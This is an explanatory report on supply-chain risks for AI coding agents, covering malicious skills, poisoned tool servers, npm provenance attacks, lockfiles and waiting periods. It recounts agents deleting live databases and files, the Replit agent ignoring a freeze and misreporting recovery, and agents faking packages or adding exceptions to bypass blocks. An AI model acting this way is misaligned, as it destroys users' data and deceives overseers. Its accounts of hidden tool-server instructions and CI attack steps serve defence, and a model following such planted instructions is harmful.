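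Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and said it should never have been possible. The freeze was evidently only an instruction to the model and did not limit its access. In response, Replit automatically separated development databases from those used by live applications and added a mode in which the agent can only plan.

The agent wrote afterwards that it had panicked and ignored instructions. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a model can produce a plausible explanation without any record of why it acted. The agent's false statement about recovery also shows that such messages can be wrong.

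Similar accidents have continued with newer models:

- In April 2026 an agent in Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds, according to Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*.
- In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 confused a live database with a test one and destroyed it. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, reports that backups restored only part of the data.
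- In September 2026 Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, as Fadilpašić (2026) describes in *'I broke something'*. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* gives the cause. A junction is a folder that really points to another location, so a command that clears it can delete files elsewhere.
- An agent with access to a production server reportedly erased the finished edit of a television season weeks before its release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

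People make such mistakes too, including confusing a test database with a live one, but a person working without an agent would have faced the same risk only if they had typed a similar command. The agents acted so quickly that someone watching would have had little chance to intervene. Both the Replit and the Opus 5 accidents would have been much less likely if the agent could have reached only a test database.

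### Skills and tool servers as a new kind of package

An agent's skills can include scripts and dependencies as well as written instructions. Suppose the tennis club's developer adds a weather skill so that the agent can warn members about rain. The agent reads the instructions and may run the scripts with all the developer's permissions. One weather skill on ClawHub, the registry for OpenClaw, looked harmless but stole the user's access keys, according to *ASTELD* (2026).

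*From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of how common malicious skills are. The researchers collected all 66,157 skills that were public on ClawHub on 20 April 2026. Their scanner flagged 2,473 as suspicious, which they then ran in isolation and reviewed by hand. They confirmed 627 as malicious, or 0.95% of the total. The true share may be somewhat higher, since scanners miss some malicious skills.

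That is about one skill in 106, not far from the estimate of one in 146 for new PyPI projects in 2025. But 552 of the 627 came from two publishers, and without their skills the share would have been 0.11%. By mid-July all their skills were gone, and only 23 of the 627 were still identifiable in the registry.

*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a lower share of malicious skills in two other registries in January 2026. The researchers ran 4,287 suspicious skills in isolated containers with fake passwords and keys, and checked whether the skills tried to steal them or did anything else their descriptions didn't mention. Manual review confirmed 157 malicious skills out of 98,380, or 0.16%. One was a calculator with a hidden script that gave the attacker control of the computer. The registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them. *MalSkills*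 (2026) found 400 confirmed cases among about 150,000 skills from seven registries, a share between the other two.

Much higher figures have also circulated. *ASTELD* cites a security audit from early 2026 that found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub (12%), and a later scan that found 824 among more than 10,700 (8%). *SKILLLITE* (2026) relays Cisco's estimate of roughly 20%, based on a similar number of malicious skills. At the time, anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish on ClawHub, and a few attackers had uploaded hundreds of skills. The registry has since grown many times larger, so these shares no longer describe it.

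As with packages, these shares don't give the risk per install. The top 10% of skills on ClawHub received 47% of downloads (Xiong and Zhang, 2026, *After the Party*). If malicious skills are mostly unpopular, the risk per install is lower than 0.95%. Attackers may also have inflated the download counts of their own skills.

Users get little help in judging a skill. Xiong and Zhang found that 78% of the skills had no stars and no comments. ClawHub shows the results of three automatic scanners, but their results conflicted on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all three had checked. Two reviewers judged a smaller set by hand, and the scanners flagged between 22% and 61% of the skills in which the reviewers found a serious concern. The reviewers counted risky skills with no malicious intent, so these percentages don't measure how well the scanners detect malware.

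Honest mistakes are much more common than malice. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) covers all 48,682 skills on ClawHub in March 2026. Among skills whose dependencies the researchers could determine, 49.6% used a dependency version with a known vulnerability. In most cases the vulnerability was already public when the author published the skill. But input from an agent could reach the vulnerable function in only 3.0% of the affected skills, so the 49.6% figure greatly overstates the danger. The researchers also confirmed that 315 skills had flaws in their own code that could let an attacker run commands.

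There is no comparable measurement of how many tool servers are malicious. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) cites a study that found 833 vulnerable servers among 67,057 registry entries. *Exposed by Design* (2026) audited 414 servers that were reachable over the internet in July 2026 and reported 47 cases of tool poisoning, the kind of hidden instruction SANDWORM_MODE used. Automated findings like these point to a weakness but don't prove that anyone intended harm.

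### Which cases had a precedent

Most of the attacks combined an established way of reaching victims with something new.

| Case | Precedent in package attacks | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q | Attackers add code to a genuine release | The harmful part was an instruction to a model |
| Nx | Stolen publishing token and install script | The malware used agents on victims' machines |
| SANDWORM_MODE | Typosquatting and worms | A tool server with hidden instructions |
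| SAP packages | Compromised packages and worms | Settings files for an agent |
| Miasma | Hijacked developer account | No known new use of agents |
| False Claude Code extension | Packages that imitate popular tools | The choice of an agent as the bait |
| Replit | None | An agent chose and ran a destructive command |

*MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and concluded that most were ordinary package attacks adapted to agents. The exceptions included skills that rewrote the agent's instructions and one that made every later session fetch and run the attacker's code.

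Past rates of package compromise are a reasonable starting point for predicting how often malicious code will reach agents' users. They are of little help in predicting how often an agent will follow a hidden instruction it receives, and no help in predicting accidental deletions.

### Why the cases don't give a rate

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collected 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. We can't calculate a rate from these cases, because nobody has published how many agent sessions they came from. The rate would be about one in 5,300 if there were a million sessions, and about one in 5.3 million if there were a billion. Cyera sells data security products and may not be neutral, but a neutral collection would have the same problem.

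The number of cases is uncertain. Companies have reasons to keep accidents quiet, but a deleted database is more newsworthy if an agent deleted it. Journalists rarely write about people who delete their own files, so news reports can't show whether agents cause more accidents than people do.

The makers of coding agents could use their logs to estimate much more accurately how often agents cause unintended data loss. They would need to count the commands that delete or overwrite data, ask a sample of users whether they intended each one, and record whether the users could restore what was lost. Comparing these results with a similar sample of developers working without agents would show how much agents add to the risk.

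## Signing and provenance, and whether they work for agents

Provenance is a signed record that shows where a package came from but not whether its code is harmless. At least four times between May and September 2026, attackers published malicious releases of genuine npm packages, and those releases had valid provenance. Few packages have provenance and installers rarely check it by default, so it currently protects agents about as little as it protects people.

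### How a package gets its provenance

Suppose the tennis club's developer turns the booking calendar into an npm package, `court-calendar`, and keeps the source code on GitHub in the repository `club/court-calendar`. GitHub Actions, a service that runs automatic jobs for a repository, builds each release by following a workflow, which is a file of instructions in the same repository. A release with provenance then goes roughly like this:

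1. The developer starts a release, and GitHub Actions runs the workflow.
2. GitHub gives the job a signed identity token that names the repository, the workflow and the branch (the line of development) it is running on.
3. The job sends the token to Sigstore, a public signing service, which returns a short-lived certificate for that identity.
4. The job signs a record that links the package file to the repository, the workflow and the exact commit. Sigstore enters the signature in a permanent public log.
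5. npm receives the package along with the signed record.

GitHub (2023) introduced this process for npm, and PyPI has a similar one. Because the certificate expires quickly, maintainers have no long-lived signing key for an attacker to steal.

npm also signs every release with a key of its own, as Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, explains. That signature shows that a file came from npm unaltered. A malicious release gets one too.

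In trusted publishing, the same kind of identity token authorizes a release. The maintainer tells npm which repository and workflow file may release the package, and npm accepts a token from that workflow in place of a stored password or key. npm has offered this since July 2025 and adds provenance automatically, according to GitHub (2025), though not for private repositories.

### What a valid result proves

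If the provenance of `court-calendar` is valid, a particular workflow built the package file from a particular commit in `club/court-calendar`, and nobody has changed the file since. This doesn't prove that the developer wanted the release, that anyone reviewed the commit, or that the code is safe.

Even the link to the commit is only as trustworthy as the build service that records it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a standard for grading how far a build can be trusted. At Build Level 2, a hosted service runs the build and signs the provenance. Level 3 also requires isolation, so that one build can't tamper with another and the code being built can't reach the signing credentials. npm's built-in provenance meets Level 2, according to SLSA (2026). An attacker who gets code into such a build can therefore produce a malicious package with valid provenance.

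### How common provenance is, and who checks it

Two measurements of provenance adoption from 2026 seem to conflict. In *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) looked at the latest release of every package on npm, PyPI and the Rust and Ruby registries. Between 2.0% and 6.6% had provenance or a comparable record, depending on the registry. Santos-Grueiro found provenance on at least one release of 43% of npm packages and 40% of PyPI packages.

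The second study sampled only packages with at least four releases in about two and a half years, and favoured projects that publish often. In one of its samples, only 13.7% of randomly chosen candidates met the release requirement. If 43% of those packages had provenance and none of the rest did, the share for all packages would be about 6%, close to the figures from Solarin and colleagues. Provenance is fairly common among active projects but rare in the registries as a whole.

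Build-service compatibility is probably no longer the main obstacle to trusted publishing. GitHub's *npm trusted publishing now supports CircleCI* (2026) reports that by April 2026, trusted publishing worked with the build services of a large majority of npm publishers. Many of those publishers still haven't set it up.

Provenance also helps only if someone checks it. npm checks it when a user runs a separate command, `npm audit signatures`, according to the developer blog Adventures in Nodeland. An ordinary `npm install` accepts packages with or without provenance.

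pnpm, another installer for npm packages, has offered a stricter rule since November 2025. It refuses a release if an earlier release of the same package had stronger evidence of its origin. The rule is off by default, and Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories that had switched it on.

Santos-Grueiro also found that the rule blocked the latest version of 16 of the 1,000 most popular packages (1.6%) and 7.6% of a sample of recently updated ones. One release, semver 6.3.1, caused 14 of the 16 failures among popular packages. Maintainers had published it by hand as a security fix for people still using an old major version. The rule blocked the fix because it looked like an attack, and 994 repositories had added an exception for that release.

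### Three attacks with valid provenance

In the TanStack attack of 11 May 2026, the attacker never stole an npm token, according to TanStack's post-mortem, reposted as traeai's *Postmortem*. The attacker instead reached the release process from outside, in steps that the advisory OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026) and SLSA describe:

1. The attacker made a fork of TanStack's repository and opened a pull request. A workflow that measured the size of the code ran the attacker's changes with the rights of the main repository.
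2. Those changes put malicious files in a cache, a store of downloaded packages that later builds reuse to save time.
3. TanStack's genuine release workflow loaded the cache, so the attacker's code ran inside it.
4. That code read the identity token from the build machine's memory and used it to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages.

The provenance accurately listed the right repository, the right workflow and the main branch. A user who compared these details with those of an earlier release would have found no difference.

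The SLSA project argues that a Level 3 build service would have prevented the cache poisoning in step 2. The project has an interest in defending its standard, but the argument is convincing because Level 3 explicitly forbids one build from altering another's cache. The unsafe workflow in step 1 falls outside the standard. New packages also appeared on npm even though the release workflow's tests had failed, and nobody was watching for that combination. The project thinks an alert on it could have shortened the exposure window by hours.

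At least one expert also misjudged the malicious packages' origin. The packages downloaded code from an address inside `tanstack/router`, so SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* (2026) concluded that the attacker could write to that repository. According to the advisory, the attacker needed only a fork, because GitHub makes commits from any fork available under the original project's address.

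Three weeks later, an attacker used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to publish more than 30 malicious packages. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) reconstructs how. Red Hat protected its main branch, so the attacker created new branches, some of which existed for only a second, and added a workflow with the same file name as the genuine one. npm's default check covers the repository and the file name but not the branch, so it accepted the releases. In simplified form, the provenance of one of them read:

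```text
package:     @redhat-cloud-services/types 3.6.1
repository:  RedHatInsights/frontend-components
workflow:    .github/workflows/ci.yaml
branch:      oidc-61fff775
commit:      8bf05125
```

The branch name is the only suspicious line, and nothing in the publishing process checked it. Maintainers can restrict publishing to chosen branches through an optional GitHub setting. BoostSecurity infers that Red Hat had not used it, because releases from arbitrary branches succeeded. Arrange Act Assert's *The trusted publishing setting that would have blocked the npm snapshot-branch attacks* describes another series of attacks that worked the same way. PyPI's trusted publishing also doesn't restrict branches by default.

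On 28 August an attacker needed even less access to attack openapi-react-query-codegen, a package that generates code for calling web services and has about 671,000 downloads a month. Its release workflow started whenever anyone wrote "npm publish" in a comment on a pull request. According to SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again* (2026), the workflow then fetched the code from that pull request and installed its dependencies, which ran the attacker's install script in a job that was allowed to request an identity token. The maintainer's note on the fix gives the same explanation.

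The attacker published ten malicious versions, all with valid provenance, as Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) confirms. The second batch began 45 seconds after the first public warning. npm had removed all ten about three hours and ten minutes after the first was published. The malware was a worm that could republish itself on npm, PyPI and the Ruby registry, according to Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm*.

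The fourth case came in September. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company CloudSEK linked a group of attacks to another compromised npm package with valid provenance.

### A publishing permission tied to a name

In October 2026, the security company Bloom Security disclosed a flaw in npm itself. Suppose the tennis club sets up trusted publishing for `court-calendar` but renames its GitHub account from `club` to `riverside-club` before using it. A stranger could then register the old name, create a repository called `court-calendar` with a workflow file of the right name, and publish a new version of the club's package.

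This worked because npm had recorded the repository by name. GitHub also gives each repository a permanent number and includes it in the identity token, but npm did not use that number until the first successful release from that repository (The Hacker News, *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking*, 2026). Packages with a version already released through trusted publishing were therefore safe from this attack.

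Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages. Together they had just over a million downloads a month, so most were obscure. When the researchers tested the attack on their own package, the release came with valid provenance naming the new owner's repository (Zorz, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*). Nobody knows whether an attacker ever used the flaw.

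Bloom reported the problem on 6 June, and GitHub, which owns npm, announced a fix on 2 October. A new trusted publishing setup now expires after 48 hours unless the maintainer publishes with it, and the first release ties the setup to the repository's permanent identity. npm also no longer accepts identity tokens from workflows triggered by comments, which closes the route used in August.

| Case | What the attacker abused | What would have stopped it |
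|---|---|---|
| TanStack, May | A shared build cache | Isolated builds, or a safer pull request workflow |
| Red Hat, June | A stolen GitHub account and an unchecked branch | Publishing only from protected branches |
| openapi-react-query-codegen, August | A release workflow that any commenter could start | Limits on who can start a release |
| npm's naming flaw, October | An abandoned repository name | Checking the repository's permanent number |

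Maintainers, GitHub or npm would have to apply almost all of these remedies. The Red Hat case was the only one in which someone installing the packages could have spotted a clear warning in the provenance.

### Stolen tokens and tracing

Defenders of provenance can reply that these cases show only the attacks that got past it. When an attacker publishes from their own computer with a stolen npm token, the release usually lacks the provenance that earlier releases had, so a rule like pnpm's can block it. Nx lost control of its packages in 2025 because of one stolen publishing token, and trusted publishing makes such tokens unnecessary.

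Santos-Grueiro tested the argument by reconstructing 12 attacks that used stolen credentials. pnpm's rule would have flagged 17 malicious releases, but for 15 of them the attackers had enough access to add the missing evidence and pass the check. They had no reason to do so because hardly anyone was checking. The rule could therefore become less effective if many people adopted it.

It also has no earlier provenance to compare against in most attacks. In a larger set of compromised npm packages from April 2023 to September 2026, only 17.5% had an earlier release with evidence of its origin. This share should grow as more projects adopt trusted publishing.

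Attackers may also steal GitHub tokens. One researcher told BoostSecurity that under trusted publishing these tokens do what npm tokens used to do, because anyone who can push code to the repository may be able to publish. The Red Hat attack supports this. npm now offers optional staged publishing, which holds each release until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor. Since September 2026, the maintainer can approve a release only after npm has finished scanning it for malware, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026).

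The case for using provenance to trace attacks is stronger. npm deleted the malicious Red Hat packages, but Sigstore's log still lists the branch and commit behind them. BoostSecurity matched these entries with GitHub's activity records and showed which account had created the branches and when. Without provenance, investigators would first have had to work out whether the attacker had used the build service.

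Provenance can also help someone rebuild a package from source and compare the result with the published file. In an attack like the one on TanStack, a clean rebuild would differ from the malicious package. But when Solarin and colleagues rebuilt packages automatically, only 53% to 87% of the completed rebuilds matched, depending on the registry. Most mismatches had ordinary causes such as different tool versions, so a mismatch alone doesn't justify blocking a package.

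### Agents that install packages

A coding agent normally installs packages with the same commands as a person, so its installs get the same checks, which usually don't cover provenance. There is no public evidence that any major harness adds a provenance check. Even the program that Bagmar and Saraf wrote to screen an agent's installs does not check provenance.

A harness could do better than most people because it can apply a rule before every install, while people may lose concentration after 50 prompts. The difficulty is choosing the rule. Requiring provenance for every package would exclude more than nine in ten. A rule like pnpm's interrupts far less, but agents install a lot of packages. Bloom estimates the number at close to 350 a month on a typical developer's machine, not counting indirect dependencies (Adebayo, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*).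 At the failure rates Santos-Grueiro measured, pnpm's rule would stop the agent about six times a month if every package were popular, and about 27 times if they all resembled the recently updated ones. These numbers are rough because Bloom sells protection against this kind of risk and its customers may not be typical.

When pnpm blocks a package, an agent trying to finish its task might add an exception, since exceptions are in the project's configuration, which an agent can usually edit. Agents in an earlier test wrote fake replacements for packages they couldn't install. The harness should therefore prevent the agent from editing the list of exceptions and send each new case to the developer.

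Provenance also does little against hallucinated packages. An attacker who registers an invented name can publish from their own repository with valid provenance, and there is no earlier release to compare it with. According to SLSA, though, provenance works well against dependency confusion, because an impostor can't produce provenance from the company's real repository. This protection only works if the installer knows which repository to expect. For an internal package, the company can record the expected repository once, and the harness can enforce it for both people and agents.

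Untrusted registries are a separate problem, and most agents in Bagmar and Saraf's tests accepted them. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) notes that signing systems mostly prove who built a package and rarely prove which registry supplied it. npm's signature on each release does identify the registry, but someone has to check it.

Signature and provenance checks work equally well whether an agent or a person installs a package. An agent's harness is a good place to turn them on, but they will stop only a minority of attacks until more packages have provenance.

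### Agents that write code

An agent that writes the feature for cancelling a booking can commit it under the developer's name. The author field doesn't prove who wrote a commit, since anyone can enter any name there. Attackers already exploit this. The malicious commits in the SAP attack listed "claude" as their author, and SafeDep found that the worm in the TanStack attack added false co-author lines.

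A cryptographic signature on the commit is stronger evidence, but it shows only that whoever made the commit had access to a certain key. If the agent runs on the developer's machine with the developer's permissions, it may be able to use the developer's key, and so may malware. The signature is then the same whether the developer, the agent or an attacker wrote the code. GitHub's record of which account pushed a commit is harder to forge than the author field, but it doesn't show who was using the account. In the Red Hat attack, the record correctly listed an employee's account, but an attacker was using it.

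Giving the agent its own account and key would help, because a signature would then show that the commit came from the agent (GitHub's Copilot agent, for example) and not from the developer. It still wouldn't show who gave the agent its task, whether the agent had also received instructions hidden in a web page, or whether anyone had read the result.

The signature also doesn't settle who is responsible for the code. A model can't be called at night to repair the booking page, so responsibility has to rest with a person or an organisation, most naturally whoever approved the change. SLSA's newer Source Track helps by recording whether a project's rules required a review, whether the change met them, and which identities took part. But many developers say they approve code they don't fully understand, and a signed approval doesn't show whether the approver understood the change.

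The harness could produce a more useful record by signing a statement that lists the model and its version, the session, the person who started it and the person who accepted the result. Researchers could use such records to find the projects that had accepted a model's flawed code, which is almost impossible today. Signing is therefore a promising way to trace problems in code that agents write, but it is not evidence of quality, and the signatures in common use don't yet include enough information for tracing.

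### Skills, tool servers and extensions

Many tool servers are ordinary npm or PyPI packages, so they can have provenance like any other package, with the same weaknesses. The malicious Red Hat releases, which apparently included some tool servers, had valid provenance. If a tool server runs on someone else's computer, provenance for a published package is weak evidence of what code is running there, because the operator can change it at any time.

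Skills are harder to sign in a meaningful way because they are mostly text that people copy, translate and edit. Users may instead see a scanner's verdict. For example, the directory skills.sh shows Gen Agent Trust Hub's *npm-trusted-publishing* (2026), an audit of a skill that explains how to set up trusted publishing. The audit gives the skill a pass and rates its risk as "SAFE". It covers what the skill contained on 15 March 2026, while a signature would identify the skill's publisher. Users need both because scanners often disagree and the publisher can release a different version the next day.

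A signed skill may tell the agent to read a web page or download a script. The signature covers only the skill's own files, so an attacker who replaces the page or script can change the agent's behaviour without touching the skill. An ordinary package that downloads files during installation has the same gap, but such instructions are a normal part of skills.

Signing would help most against imitations. The fake Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace could not have carried Anthropic's signature, so a marketplace that required one for that name would have rejected it. Signing would not have stopped the tampered Amazon Q extension, because AWS shipped it through its own release process. Most of the malicious skills found on ClawHub came from two publishers, so verifying publishers' identities might also make it easier to remove all of an attacker's skills at once, if the attacker couldn't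 open another account.

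## Lockfiles, waiting periods and limits on execution

A project can avoid most compromised releases by waiting a day before installing anything new. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 attacks and found that a strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of 41 malicious releases, whatever their provenance. Coding agents complicate this advice because they often make the opposite mistake of choosing outdated versions.

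### What a lockfile fixes

The tennis club's manifest might contain `"axios": "^1.14.0"`, which accepts 1.14.0 and any later 1.x release. The lockfile has a more specific entry, shown here in shortened form:

```json
"node_modules/axios": {
  "version": "1.14.0",
  "integrity": "sha512-..."
}
```

The last line is a hash, a fingerprint of the package file. If the file's contents change, the hash no longer matches and npm won't install it.

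According to Datadog Security Labs, the attacker who compromised axios published version 1.14.1 at 00:21 UTC on 31 March 2026. Suppose a second developer set up the booking page ten minutes later. With the lockfile, `npm ci` would have installed the harmless 1.14.0, because it installs exactly the versions listed there. Without a lockfile, `npm install` would have installed the newest version that the manifest accepts, which was the malicious one.

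A lockfile gives no protection in these situations:

- On the first install there is no lockfile yet, so npm chooses the newest version that the manifest accepts.
- An update replaces the recorded version on purpose, whether a person, a bot or an agent starts it.
- An agent that runs into a version conflict may delete the lockfile and run `npm install` to create a new one. This can change hundreds of packages that have nothing to do with the task.

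The new lockfile then records the malicious version with a valid hash, and colleagues who install from it get the same malware until the registry removes that version. A reviewer is unlikely to notice one bad version among thousands of changed lines. It is unclear how often agents regenerate lockfiles, but a harness could use `npm ci` for ordinary installs and ask the developer before an agent deletes the lockfile.

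The LiteLLM attack gives some evidence that lockfiles work. Comet's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* reports that in the company's own audit, every repository with a lockfile had stayed on a safe version. This is only one company's experience, but it fits PyPI's estimate that only 40–50% of LiteLLM installs were of the latest release.

Some code has no lockfile. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a skill's Python script names a dependency without a version. The tool that runs the script fetches the current version each time, so an attacker can publish a malicious version after people have reviewed the skill. The review can't catch the malicious code because it doesn't exist yet. Adding a lockfile for the script would prevent this with almost no effort.

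### Why pinning direct dependencies does little

Many developers try to get the same protection by pinning versions in the manifest, for example by writing `1.14.0` in place of `^1.14.0`. He, Vasilescu and Kästner (2025), in *Pinning Is Futile*, simulated what this does to a project:

1. They took the manifests of 10,000 npm packages and 10,000 other GitHub repositories as they stood in September 2022.
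2. They made a copy of each manifest with every direct dependency pinned.
3. They used an npm option to reconstruct what npm would have installed from both manifests on five dates over the following year.
4. They counted the "floating" dependencies, whose version ranges let npm install a new release automatically, along with vulnerabilities and other maintenance problems.

| Average per project | Original manifest | Direct dependencies pinned |
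|---|---|---|
| Floating dependencies | 432.4 | 427.8 |
| Known vulnerable dependencies | 2.13 | 2.70 |
| Outdated direct dependencies | 5.96 | 8.78 |
| Packages installed in more than one version | 22.4 | 23.5 |

Pinning reduced the number of floating dependencies by 1% and raised the number of vulnerable dependencies by 27%. The reduction was small because a project can pin only its direct dependencies, and the median GitHub repository in the study had 11 of those and 150 indirect ones.

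In the researchers' statistical model, pinning multiplies the number of floating dependencies by roughly 0.595 × *n*^0.084, where *n* is the number of packages in the dependency tree. Pinning therefore reduces floating dependencies by about 17% in a tree of 50 packages but increases them by about 6% in a tree of 1,000. The increase begins at 498 packages, a size that 26% of the GitHub repositories reached.

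Pinning can increase the number because npm can install several versions of the same package. Suppose the booking page pins a date library to 2.1.0, but its calendar package needs at least 2.2.0. Without the pin, npm could install one recent copy for both, but the pin makes it install two, and each may bring floating dependencies of its own.

The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The study counts ways an attack could arrive, not actual attacks. It also assumes that nobody updates a pinned version for a year, so it overstates the number of vulnerabilities for developers who do update.

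The result doesn't apply to lockfiles, which fix the versions of indirect dependencies too. He et al. recommend that applications keep a lockfile in their repository, as 44% of the GitHub repositories in their data did. But a package's lockfile doesn't fix versions for the projects that use the package.

The researchers also simulated what would happen if the maintainers of 100 well-chosen packages pinned their dependencies and reviewed every update. This cut the average reach of an attack by 30%, or by 76% if npm let those packages pass on their whole pinned dependency tree. Both figures assume that the maintainers recognise every malicious update immediately, so the real benefit would be smaller.

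### What a waiting period prevents

A lockfile controls when versions change, while a waiting period blocks versions published too recently. Under a seven-day rule, npm would have excluded axios 1.14.1 until 7 April, long after its removal. According to *Package managers need to cool down* (2026), five JavaScript package managers added such a setting between September 2025 and February 2026, and the main Python installers now have one too.

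Some tools impose a waiting period on new releases by default. Since July 2026, Dependabot, GitHub's bot for proposing dependency updates, has waited until a release is three days old before proposing it, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). The installer pnpm has had a one-day waiting period since April 2026, according to blog.stephane-robert.info. But Santos-Grueiro points out that if no version is old enough, pnpm installs one that is too new anyway, unless the developer has set the waiting period explicitly.

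The table applies two strict waiting periods to documented attacks. The windows for axios, torchtriton (a package used by the machine-learning library PyTorch) and the phone software 3CX come from *Minimum Release Age is an Underrated Supply Chain Defense* (daniakash.pages.dev).

| Attack | Exposure window | One-day wait | Seven-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Agent Framework, 2026 | under 1 hour | avoided | avoided |
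| chalk and debug, 2025 | about 2 hours | avoided | avoided |
| LiteLLM, 2026 | 2 h 32 min | avoided | avoided |
| openapi-react-query-codegen, 2026 | about 3 h 10 min | avoided | avoided |
| telnyx, 2026 | 3 h 42 min | avoided | avoided |
| axios, 2026 | about 4 hours | avoided | avoided |
| Nx, 2025 | 4 to 5 hours | avoided | avoided |
| eslint-config-prettier and @rspack/core, 2024–2025 | up to 2.5 days where known | not avoided | 4 of 5 releases avoided |
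| torchtriton, 2022 | about 5 days | not avoided | avoided |
| 3CX, 2023 | weeks | not avoided | not avoided |

These are famous cases, and people tend to discover attacks on popular packages quickly. Santos-Grueiro also examined 4,229 malicious versions of established npm packages. A public advisory appeared within a day of publication for 76% of them, and within seven days for 83%. Advisories often come after the registry has removed the package, so waiting probably avoids more attacks than these percentages indicate. Together with the 12 reconstructed attacks, these figures suggest that waiting one day avoids about 76% to 88% of malicious releases of genuine packages, and waiting seven days avoids about 83% to 98%.

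A waiting period does little against malicious code that stays hidden longer than the wait. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* gives dormant backdoors, sabotage by maintainers and compromised build systems as examples. An attacker who registers a hallucinated package name can also wait before using it.

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that waiting works only because other people install the release first and are harmed if it is malicious. This is partly true, but automatic scanners, like the one that apparently caught keyv within minutes, can detect an attack before anyone is infected. If everyone waited, scanners would still catch many attacks, but attacks that people notice only after an infection would probably stay up longer.

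### The cost in delayed fixes

A waiting period without exceptions also delays security fixes. Suppose the booking page's dependencies publish 20 fixes a year and the developer would otherwise install each one immediately. A one-day wait adds 20 days of exposure a year, summed across the flaws, and a seven-day wait adds 140. Most of those flaws may never matter to the booking page, but attackers can study a published fix to learn how to exploit the old version.

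For many projects, a waiting period of a few days adds little to the time they already take to adopt a security fix. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) looked at Java projects that received Dependabot's security updates. Even without a deliberate waiting period, the project adopted the fixed version more than 30 days after its release in 63.8% of cases, and more than 90 days after in 46.9%. A seven-day wait matters most in well-maintained projects, which would otherwise have updated promptly.

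Developers who choose a waiting period usually choose a week. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) found in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* that 135 of 1,462 popular repositories had adopted one by April 2026. Of the configurations with a general delay, 64.3% used seven days. Warnings from security checkers prompted many of these decisions, and one checker, zizmor, flags any delay shorter than seven days by default. The choice may therefore reflect the tool's default more than how developers weigh attacks against delayed fixes.

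### Agents that declare old versions

*YUL* measures how often agents choose a version that is already out of date. The researchers wrote 60 tasks, ten for each of six systems for obtaining packages or other shared code. A task might ask for a script that does heavy matrix calculations, without mentioning a package or version. Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in OpenCode attempted every task three times.

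A declaration counted as stale if it didn't allow the package's latest release. The table leaves out runs in which the agent never declared the expected package, for instance because it wrote the feature itself.

| System | Stale runs, Opus 5.5 | Stale runs, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
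| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
| PyPI (Python) | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |
| npm (JavaScript) | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| All | 42 of 146 (29%) | 54 of 139 (39%) |

Almost all the stale versions were in GitHub Actions and Maven, where the agents had no command that looked up the latest version and wrote it into the file. In GitHub Actions, both agents typed a version from memory, such as version 4 of a common component whose latest release was 7.0.1. In the other four systems, they mostly used commands such as `npm install`, which do the lookup automatically.

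For Maven, Opus 5.5 looked up versions in the registry in 24 of 30 runs, while DeepSeek did so in only 14. Looking up a version didn't always help. DeepSeek twice used an outdated search index, and in another run it found the latest release of a database library but used a much older one "for predictability".

The overall rates depend heavily on the mix of tasks. Without GitHub Actions, they fall to 10% for Opus 5.5 and 22% for DeepSeek. A stale version isn't necessarily vulnerable, and sometimes it is the right choice. Both agents deliberately chose an old version of the Kotlin programming language for a project that had to run on a very old version of Java.

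The researchers' tool, also called YUL, checks a manifest before the agent can save it. If a dependency is stale or doesn't exist, the tool blocks the change, and it gives the latest release for a stale one. The agent then tries again. The tool also checks install commands that request a specific version.

The researchers repeated all the tasks with the tool switched on. Opus 5.5 tried to declare a stale version in 42 runs and DeepSeek in 54, coincidentally the same counts as before. Opus 5.5 ended up with the latest release in 39 of those 42 runs (93%), and DeepSeek in 52 of its 54 (96%). In two of the three failed Opus 5.5 runs, the tool missed an unusual form of declaration. In the third, the agent deliberately chose the stale version for compatibility.

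In the two failed DeepSeek runs, the model treated the tool's correction as a possible prompt injection because the recommended releases were newer than its training data. DeepSeek raised this possibility in 11 runs altogether, though it often dismissed it after checking. Opus 5.5 never raised it, probably because Claude Code instructs the model to treat such messages as coming from the user, while OpenCode presented them as an error from an unknown source. A harness that blocks an action should therefore make clear who is blocking it and why.

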